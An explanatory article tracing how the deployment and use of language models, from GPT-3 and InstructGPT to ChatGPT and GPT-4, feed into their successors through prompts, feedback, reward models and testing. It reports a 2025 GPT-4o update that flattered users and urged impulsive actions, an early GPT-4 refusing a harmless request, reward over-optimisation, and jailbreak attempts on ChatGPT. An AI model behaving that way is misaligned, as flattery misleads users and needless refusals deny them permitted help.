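# How the release and use of one language model shape the next, from GPT-3 to 2026

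## How a deployed model can influence its successor

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Developers replace their models often, and many people have used each one by the time its successor arrives. What those people asked for, liked, complained about and paid for can all affect the next model. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successive models to users so that it can learn from each before releasing the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the reasoning. The company once expected advanced AI to arrive in a single jump, and so at first it held back GPT-2, an early model. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks it can learn from each one how to make the next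 one safe.

It is hard to tell how much the use of one model improves the next, if at all, because use affects the successor in several ways at once and other things also improve between releases.

### How developers build and revise a model

Developers start with pre-training, the largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model fills the gap more or less at random. The training process slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and repeats this over millions of sentences until "right" or "around" becomes a likely guess. The model can then continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions.

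Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. Staff first train the model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

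People cannot rate every response in a process of this size, so developers train a reward model, a second model that learns from a limited number of human judgements to score responses as people would. These judgements are often preference data, records of which of two or more responses a person judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores more highly. The account of GPT-3 and InstructGPT covers the formulas.

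A new generation is a model that a developer releases as the successor to an earlier one, as GPT-4 was to GPT-3. An update is a retrained version released under the same name. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates of GPT-4o, each with new post-training. The effect of user feedback is hard to isolate in a new generation, because new pre-training, more computing power and new methods may all arrive together. It is only slightly easier to isolate in an update, because OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model.

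### A conversation does not retrain the model

Chatbots generally do not learn from each conversation as it happens, though many people believe they do. The model stays the same until its developer retrains it, as the University of Sydney (2025) explains in a guide for ordinary users, and without extra software each new session starts without any information from earlier ones.

A deployed model can seem to learn from its users even when its weights don't change. Within a conversation, the application sends the earlier messages to the model along with the latest one, so a correction can affect the next reply. Across conversations, many products now have a feature called memory, which *AI amnesia* (Kumari, 2026) describes as stored information that the application retrieves and adds to a new conversation. This lets a chatbot account for a nut allergy the user mentioned a week earlier. OpenAI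 has separate settings for memory and for using chats to improve its models, so a user can have one without the other.

Learning in the stronger sense requires a training run, which may come weeks or months later and changes the model for all users. Some developers of coding tools have shortened the wait by continuously retraining their models on live use, but those models still learn through training runs.

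### The routes from use to successor

The simplest way a deployed model can influence its successor is through users' prompts, which show the developer what people want. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), lists preparing for a doctor's visit among the uses people found for ChatGPT. If thousands of users paste in blood-test results and ask what the numbers mean, staff can add such requests to the prompts used to train the next model, without anyone having to rate an answer.

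Developers can turn users' ratings and behaviour into reward for training a model. A user signal is anything a user does that a developer reads as a judgement of a response, such as tapping a heart under a poem or asking for the poem again in different words. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several signals that a developer might choose, including thumbs up or down, whether the person keeps chatting, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the person comes back the following day. The team, working at Meta, chose the heart and trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a response would receive one. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so this signal captured very little of what people thought of the responses.

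An A/B test uses behaviour differently, to help staff decide which finished candidate to ship. The results need not be used for training. The company gives a new version to randomly chosen users, leaves the rest with the old one, and compares the two groups. If the new version answered cooking questions in half the words, for example, OpenAI would look at thumbs up and down, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of usage. Because users are assigned at random, staff can attribute differences between the groups to the model, but they learn only about what they chose to measure.

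Incidents with a deployed model lead developers to add tests and safeguards for later ones. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and, by OpenAI's own account, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and began adding tests to its pre-launch checks for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Later models then have to pass tests that the withdrawn update did not undergo.

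A model's published outputs can enter a later model's training data without the developer planning it. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how to fix a leaking tap and paste the reply into a public forum. OpenAI trains on freely accessible web pages, including forum and blog posts, so the reply can end up in the pre-training text of one of its later models. Other developers that gather public web text can also pick it up. OpenAI filters what it collects, and website owners can opt out of its crawling.

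Revenue is the least direct way a deployed model influences its successor. The company spends part of its subscription income on computing power for the next model. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, calls this a flywheel. By her figures, OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. The figures come from a post promoting the business, and they do not establish whether revenue drove the growth in capacity or capacity drove the growth in revenue. Friar argues partly for the second, saying that more computing power would have brought in customers sooner. She does not say how much of the capacity was used to train new models and how much to run existing ones for users.

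### One disliked answer

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives a small example that can be used to follow the whole process. A user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The assistant replies with a full sentence, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only."

When a user objects to an answer, the model receives the objection along with the rest of the conversation, and its next reply may well be just "YES". If the user closes the window there, the next customer gets the same model that made the mistake.

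Users have some control over whether their conversations help train later models. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves by further training on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets consumers choose whether to allow such training. Users can also submit feedback. If a user presses thumbs-down on Claude, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's identity, and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. A complaint typed in the chat is a less obvious signal, and someone has to search for it.

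Next, people at the company have to decide what the complaint means. Some complaints reflect the user's preferences more than a fault in the answer. If a person asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the first recipe was not wrong, and a model that learned to make all pasta vegan would be worse. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to separate such complaints from those that would apply to anyone asking the same question. The model put 47.9% of complaints from real conversations in the second group, and a human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions. The yes-or-no complaint would probably belong in that group too, since the assistant had ignored a plain instruction.

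A paid reviewer may then read the exchange. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real prompts. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which describes Cox's findings, the reviewer summarises what the user was trying to do and scores several versions of the reply from one to seven. The guidelines reflect the company's preference for fewer emojis, less flattery and more restrained language. A reviewer could give a bare "YES" a seven and the full sentence a three, turning the user's irritation into a score that the reviewer chose.

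That number, or the thumbs-down itself, can go into the data for a reward model. Han and colleagues at Meta trained theirs on a million examples, so a single complaint has almost no effect unless many other people make the same one. Staff also decide how much weight this reward model gets relative to the others. Han and colleagues kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed and tried three different weights for the heart score. Reinforcement learning runs after the weights are set, and if the process works, the retrained candidate tends to answer such questions in one word.

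The developer still has to evaluate the candidate before release. Testers may have added a check on one-word answers. OpenAI says that data which business customers agree to share informs its later evaluations as well as its training. An A/B test may show that users prefer the new version, or that they find it curt. Managers consider the results when deciding whether to launch, but good results do not guarantee a launch. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it liked it.

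The same answer can also affect the next model indirectly. The user might post the exchange on a forum as a joke, where a crawler collects it, including the wrong answer. Or the user might cancel their subscription, which takes a few dollars out of the next model's budget, while the developer learns almost nothing about why they left.

### What else makes a successor better

A model can improve on its predecessor for reasons unrelated to user complaints. Its developer may have used more computing power, better data that didn't come from users, or better algorithms, meaning training methods that get more out of the same computing power. OpenAI lists commercial partners and paid human trainers among its data sources, and says it increasingly uses synthetic data, which its own models help generate. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that the company guides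 Claude's training partly with a written list of principles for judging outputs. These principles can affect training without any user ratings.

The term "human feedback" is ambiguous here. In RLHF, it has mostly come from annotators following a rulebook, and Han and colleagues developed their method because annotators' judgements may not match ordinary users' priorities. Contractors such as those in Project Lily fall somewhere between annotators and users, since they apply the company's rules to real users' conversations. Use also contributes to the gain from computing power, even without feedback, because subscribers who never rate an answer still help pay for the next data centre.

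No developer appears to publish a breakdown of how much each source contributes. OpenAI credits "research breakthroughs as well as exposure to real-world problems and data" without giving proportions. Friar, writing about the business, links the big jumps in capability to research that computing power makes possible. Training the same model twice, with and without its users' data, and comparing the results on tasks that people care about would help show how much that data contributes. Han and colleagues came close to doing this for one signal, since their three candidates differed only in the weight on hearts, but hearts were also the main thing they measured with live users.

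Outside researchers have had to study smaller questions, and they disagree. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to improve models using the content of complaints found in chat logs. This helped on short questions that people had designed for testing, but not on longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that automatic judges overlook some of the faults that models fix with the help of user feedback, which would make feedback look less useful in experiments than it is. They asked two models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, the stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, fixed the fault in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 26% and 53%. Yet when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, a third model acting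 as judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

Gemini repaired more answers without a complaint than Qwen did with one, which suggests that a stronger model can make up for a good deal of missing feedback, though the two models differ in more than size. The models only revised existing answers, and their weights did not change, so the gain from feedback may not carry over to a successor. The success rates on real conversations are also uncertain, because a model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, on answers that the researchers had deliberately spoiled. On those answers, feedback raised the stronger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's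 from 42.7% to 77.9%, but a model wrote the complaints using exact information about what was wrong.

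## From GPT-3 to InstructGPT, 2020–2022

OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Earlier that year, researchers at the company had published results suggesting that a model of that size would predict text better than smaller ones. But better prediction did not make a model equally better at doing what people asked. In 2022, the smallest version of InstructGPT was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, yet people preferred its answers to GPT-3's. It had been trained partly on requests that customers had typed into an earlier version of InstructGPT.

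### Why a larger model should predict better

In pre-training, a model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Researchers score the model by its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

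Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss falls as training grows. They trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and found that a short formula fitted the results:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computation used in training, and C_c is a constant fitted to the data. Relationships of this form are called power laws. The formula assumes that the developer has enough text and chooses the best model size for a given C.

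If a developer uses ten times as much computation, the loss is multiplied by 10 to the power of −0.05, or about 0.89, so it falls by about 11%. A loss of 2 becomes 1.78, and the typical probability of the right token rises from 13.5% to about 17%. The next tenfold increase reduces the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the computation, since 2 to the power of 20 is roughly a million.

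These returns were small but regular enough to plan with, and the trend held across eight orders of magnitude of computation. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text, because larger models need fewer examples to reach the same loss. They expected performance to keep improving as models grew.

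GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than the largest model in that range, so applying the formula to it meant extrapolating a long way. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local descriptions of experiments, since different experiments can give different slopes. It also adds a floor to the formula, a loss that no amount of computation can remove. Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to level off too, because nobody can predict natural language perfectly. They estimated that their formulas would break down at or before about a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters fall within that margin.

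### What a lower loss does not promise

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would bring better results on tasks that people care about. For truthfulness, it sometimes brought worse results. A model that predicts human writing more accurately can also reproduce the superstitions in it more accurately. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a myth or misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model tested, with 350 million parameters, answered "You smash a mirror." The largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

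The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of models similar to GPT-3, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best result came from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, which avoided falsehood on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could look things up online.

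Two features of the test make the larger models look worse than they were. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, so a small model could score well with uninformative answers, and the larger models gave more informative ones. When choosing 437 of the 817 questions, the team also discarded those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which lowers that model's score. But the same trend appeared in GPT-Neo/J, which they had not used to choose questions. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same wording, so size did not harm question answering in general. But where the web is often wrong, a model that imitates it better can be wrong more often. Lin and colleagues thought that training models on some goal other than imitating web text was a more promising remedy than making them larger.

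### The GPT-3 API

In June 2020, OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get text back. The API started with a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). When OpenAI (2020) announced a licence to Microsoft that September, it said it had received tens of thousands of applications for access to the API.

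Customers got GPT-3 to do a task largely by showing it examples. A customer who wanted to sort tweets by mood could paste in a few tweets with the right labels, add a new tweet, and leave its label blank. GPT-3 would continue the pattern by filling in the label. Researchers call this kind of input a few-shot prompt.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The income would help pay for research. The models were too expensive for most smaller firms to run themselves. OpenAI could also cut off customers who misused the model, which it could not do after publishing the weights. Worry about misuse had also led it to hold back GPT-2 at first. Before a customer's product went live, it had to pass a review in which OpenAI asked, among other things, how open-ended the product was and who would use it.

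OpenAI admitted that it could not foresee every use, and it wanted to see what problems arose in practice. Selling access also served that aim, because customers' requests came to the company's own servers.

In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI explains that its rules and monitoring initially focused on dangers it had anticipated, such as misleading political content and, for its coding model Codex, malicious software. But it then caught and stopped hundreds of people or groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

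OpenAI had also capped the length of outputs as a safeguard, because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study of longer outputs suggested that the cap did little to prevent violations of OpenAI's policies. The company came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

Use of the API also exposed gaps in academic safety tests. Some covered only gender bias about occupations, and some used multiple-choice questions although customers were asking the model to write freely. The tests also missed kinds of output that OpenAI had found accompanied misuse, such as erotic content. OpenAI built its own measures of toxic text, as well as classifiers to detect hate speech, violence, self-harm and other content its policy banned. It then used these tools to filter pre-training data for later models. It had filtered GPT-3's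 data less strictly than it might have, because at first it saw GPT-3 as an internal research project.

OpenAI's account is evidence that its first guesses about misuse were incomplete. It is weaker evidence of which type of misuse was most common, because OpenAI didn't break the cases down by type and could only count those it detected.

### How OpenAI collected requests for InstructGPT

GPT-3 continued text, so customers often had to phrase a request as text for it to continue. To get baby names, someone might type "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." Plain instructions often failed. In one example, someone asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. Instead of the story, it wrote three more assignments for stories that weren't about a frog.

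*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. The team called the resulting models InstructGPT. The training required instructions, and GPT-3's customers did not write many, so hired contractors, called labellers, wrote the first ones. They made up some tasks freely. For others, they wrote an instruction with several sample questions and answers. They based a third group on the uses that people had described when applying for the API. A separate labeller had first turned those applications into vague descriptions that hid who had sent them.

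OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on this material and released it as a beta in early 2021. People who tried that model supplied most of the customer prompts for the version described in the paper, so GPT-3 contributed to those prompts only indirectly.

The team took these prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers could experiment with OpenAI's models, and left out requests from customers' finished products. Consent was easier to obtain there. Each time users switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI notified them that it could use their prompts to train future versions. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept no more than about 200 from any one customer, and filtered the training set for personal information. It also kept customers in the training set out of the test set, so that a model could not score well because it had trained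 on the same customer's requests.

Over 96% of the remaining prompts were in English. In the set used for the reward model, 45.6% of customers' prompts asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12.4% were open questions, and 11.2% asked for ideas.

### The three training stages

InstructGPT's training had three stages, each with its own set of prompts. Labellers wrote most of the prompts for the first stage, and customers wrote most of those for the other two.

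| Stage | What labellers did with each prompt | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Wrote a good answer | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | Ranked four to nine answers | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 |

The first figure is higher than the number of separate tasks labellers invented, because the team often made several prompts from one instruction by attaching different examples to it.

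In supervised fine-tuning, the team trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that labellers had written, going through the data sixteen times. After the first pass, the model was overfitting, which means it was learning its training answers so closely that its loss on unseen answers got worse. Further passes still improved people's ratings of its output. Because loss was again a poor guide to what people wanted, the team chose the final version by its reward-model score.

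**The reward model.** Labellers next ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. For a single pair, the loss to be minimised is:

$$-\log \sigma(d), \qquad d = r_\theta(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r_\theta(x, y_{\text{worse}})$$

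In the formula, x is the prompt, y_better is the answer the labeller preferred, and y_worse is the other answer. The reward model, whose weights are θ, gives each answer a score r. The function σ turns d, the difference between the two scores, into a probability. The team averaged this loss over the pairs from each ranking, then over all the rankings in the dataset.

For a request for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career, the reward model might give answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer A. If the labeller prefers A, the loss for this pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller prefers B, which had a predicted chance of only 27%, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other, with a larger correction when the prediction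 was wrong. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. The team therefore shifted all the scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero.

The team tested how well a reward model could predict the preferences of people it had not learned from. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. It picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time for the fifth group, against 72.4% for the groups it had trained on. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the model predicted a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller would have.

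**Reinforcement learning.** In the last stage, the language model received a customer's prompt, wrote one response and got one score from the reward model. There the exercise ended, so whatever the customer might have said next had no effect. The team used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to adjust the model's weights, φ, so as to increase this objective:

$$E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log\pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

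E stands for an average, π^RL(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, and π^SFT(y|x) for the probability that the supervised model gives to it. The first term is the reward score. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The penalty discourages responses that the supervised model would have been much less likely to write. Without such a limit, training can lead to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls.

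The team set β, the strength of the penalty, to 0.02. Suppose response A scores 1.5 and is twenty tokens long, and the model in training gives each token twice the probability that the supervised model gave it. The ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response is 2 to the power of 20. Its natural logarithm is 13.9, so the penalty is 0.28, which reduces A's score to 1.22. Response B scores only 1.3, but both models are equally likely to write it, so it has no penalty and contributes more to the objective than A. When the team tried different strengths, labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with a penalty a hundred times stronger. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

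The final term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary pre-training text well. The team added it after reinforcement learning had made the model worse at standard language tests, and set its strength, γ, to 27.8. Ouyang and colleagues use "InstructGPT" to mean models trained with this term, unless they say otherwise.

All of this took much less computation than pre-training. The last stage took 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in one day by a computer that performs 10^15 operations a second.

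### What improved and what got worse

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose requests they had not used in training. Labellers preferred the outputs of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula relating loss to model size, which has an exponent of 0.076, a model 135 times larger should have a loss about 31% lower. GPT-3 should therefore have been much better at predicting text, even though labellers found its answers less useful.

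Labellers chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). Two members of the team each spent an hour looking for text to put before the instruction so that GPT-3 would follow it. When GPT-3 was given the best of these prompts, the figure fell to 71% (±4 points).

Prompts written for InstructGPT might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, both in this test and when the judges were labellers who had produced none of the training data. The gain therefore did not depend on the particular customers, style of prompt or judges used in training. But the new judges came from the same hiring firms as the old ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what the public would prefer.

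A comparison with public datasets tests the value of deployment more directly. The team trained two copies of the largest GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a collection of academic language tasks with instructions, one using FLAN and the other T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the academic tasks didn't match what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

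That result is weaker evidence for the value of customers' prompts than it seems. The FLAN and T0 models were trained without a reward model or reinforcement learning, so it is fairer to compare them with the supervised model. The supervised model also beat them, but labellers had written 89% of its prompts. Isolating the effect of customers' prompts would have required a comparison with a model trained in the same three stages on labellers' prompts alone, and that comparison is missing.

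Truthfulness improved, but how much depends on the measure. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, with the standard question-and-answer prompt, an automatic scorer rated 25% of the largest GPT-3's answers as both truthful and informative, compared with 69% for the largest InstructGPT. The InstructGPT paper's acknowledgements credit Lin and Evans, two of TruthfulQA's creators, with pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. When people judged the answers, the improvement was significant but small, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

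Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the instruction. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, and about the same number without that instruction. When told to be biased and offensive, the largest InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, with an average score of 0.40 against 0.29. A model that follows instructions more reliably will also follow harmful ones more reliably, unless its developer trains it to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues left that training for later work. InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

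Training on customers' requests also made the model somewhat worse on standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax. The table shows results for the largest models, prompted without worked examples. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pre-training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
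| DROP, reasoning about numbers in a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE, judging whether a conclusion follows (accuracy, %) | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

F1 measures overlap with a correct answer, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. Mixing in pre-training text recovered most of the lost performance on SQuAD v2 and translation, but very little on DROP. The supervised model had scored only 15.8 on DROP, so reinforcement learning was probably not the only cause of the loss on that benchmark. InstructGPT was the better model for a customer who wanted help with an advertisement, but GPT-3 might have been better for one who extracted figures from reports.

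### Whose preferences the model learned

Most of the training prompts came from customers, and about 40 paid contractors decided what counted as a good answer. OpenAI hired these labellers through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and selected them partly for how well they agreed with its own researchers. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, around three-quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. OpenAI asked only one labeller to judge most comparisons, so the data rarely recorded disagreements between labellers.

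The researchers' views influenced InstructGPT through the labelling instructions and through their answers to labellers' questions in a shared chat room. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, and listed several. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. The labellers might then have preferred cautious answers, and the reward model would have learned to score them highly.

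The labellers' instructions also changed between training and final evaluation, so the model was judged by a somewhat different standard from the one it had learned. When producing the training data, labellers put helpfulness to the user ahead of truth and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the team told them to put truth and harmlessness first in most tasks, because it cared most about those.

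Customers were also an unusual group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees, which skewed the group towards people in the company's networks. Many were developers building products for other people, and the developers' interests could differ from those of their users. A developer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, when those people would rather finish and leave. Labellers could not have corrected for this, because they had to guess what the writer of a prompt wanted without knowing what product it was for or who would read the answer.

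Ouyang and colleagues set out to show that their method could fit a model to the preferences of a particular group, and the results support that. They do not claim that their labellers, their customers or they themselves were the right people to decide how the model should behave. It is less certain whether the model also satisfied the people who had sent the prompts, because contractors made all the preference judgements in the study. OpenAI wrote in March 2022 that developers, its actual customers, "overwhelmingly prefer" InstructGPT to GPT-3, but it published no figures with that statement.

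## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the case for learning by release, 2022–2025

InstructGPT learned from customers' requests, but contractors decided which answers were good. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, and asked users to report bad answers. After releasing the next generation, GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI began to argue more openly that nobody can make advanced models safe without releasing earlier ones.

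### A free chatbot

OpenAI did not expect much from ChatGPT. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reports that the company presented it to a journalist the day before the launch as an incremental update to InstructGPT. OpenAI trained the two models in almost the same way. For ChatGPT, it started from a GPT-3.5 model and paid trainers to write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, according to the launch announcement (OpenAI, 2022). Trainers also chatted with the bot and ranked alternative versions of its messages. ChatGPT was better than InstructGPT at spotting a false premise. When someone asked about Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be here, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

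The API had mostly shown OpenAI what developers wanted, whereas ChatGPT was open to the general public. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes a press account in which OpenAI staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it within five days. According to the same account, many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise that it had launched.

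Users could report bad answers in ChatGPT's interface, as well as harmless content that the filter running alongside the model had blocked and harmful content it had let through. People who sent feedback could enter a contest to win up to $500 in API credits. OpenAI particularly wanted to hear about harm that could arise in ordinary use and about risks it had not thought of. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, says staff regarded the launch as a "research preview", meant partly to fix flaws with the public's help.

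OpenAI already knew about some of the flaws. ChatGPT's answers were often too long, which the company attributed partly to its paid trainers, who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough. Users had no such reason to favour length, so OpenAI could in principle use their complaints to correct the trainers' bias.

Some users tried to jailbreak ChatGPT, which means writing prompts that get a model to break its rules. OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times in its first few months, and Heaven's article, quoted in Willison (2023), describes one way it dealt with jailbreaks. Researchers had one chatbot attack another with text designed to make it misbehave, then added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data.

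### What GPT-4 took from earlier models

GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT's launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The vast majority of its pre-training text dated from before October 2021. ChatGPT's users therefore had little or no chance to influence the pre-trained model, but they could still affect its post-training and testing. OpenAI worked on the model and its deployment plan from early August until its release on 14 March 2023, and ChatGPT was in public use for the last three and a half months of that period.

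OpenAI used prompts from its earlier products to teach GPT-4 when to refuse requests. An early version of the model gave a general outline of how to make a bomb but refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI thought such errors could arise when its instructions to labellers were unclear about some cases.

To correct them, the company added rule-based reward models, in which GPT-4 itself sorts responses into categories using a rubric written by people. In one example, the categories are a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a poor style (evasive or rambling), disallowed content, and a safe answer. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe. The released model declined to discuss bombs, and it told the smoker that it could not endorse smoking but suggested duty-free shops.

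This reward supplemented the ordinary reward model's score, and the two could conflict. For example, if the ordinary model gives a detailed harmful answer 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5, and the two rewards are simply added, the rule-based reward has to favour the refusal by more than 1.5 for the refusal to score higher. OpenAI calculated weights to overcome such preferences and rewrote some of the conflicting preference data. It also used its models to turn harmful requests into harmless ones with nearly the same wording, so that GPT-4 would not learn to refuse requests merely because they looked suspicious.

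The prompts for this work came mainly from traffic on OpenAI's own products, with users' consent. Models and human reviewers sorted these prompts by topic. Other prompts came from expert testers, existing datasets and the models.

To reduce false claims about the world, OpenAI also collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue, gathered further comparisons from labellers, and trained its reward models on both. It used GPT-4 to address a different fault, adding details that are not in a text the user has supplied. GPT-4 wrote an answer, listed anything in it that was made up, rewrote the answer without those parts and checked again, up to five times. Each successful repair produced a worse and a better answer for training the reward model.

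### What the safety work achieved, by OpenAI's figures

The table shows OpenAI's own figures, reported in March 2023. Many come from internal tests that outsiders could not repeat.

| Measure | GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Answering requests for disallowed content | 82% less often |
| Following OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests, such as medical advice | 29% more often |
| Toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, a public test | 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% |
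| Avoiding false claims about the world | 19 percentage points higher |
| Avoiding additions to a supplied text | 29 percentage points higher |
| Labellers' preferences on 5,214 prompts from users | Preferred on 70.2% of prompts |

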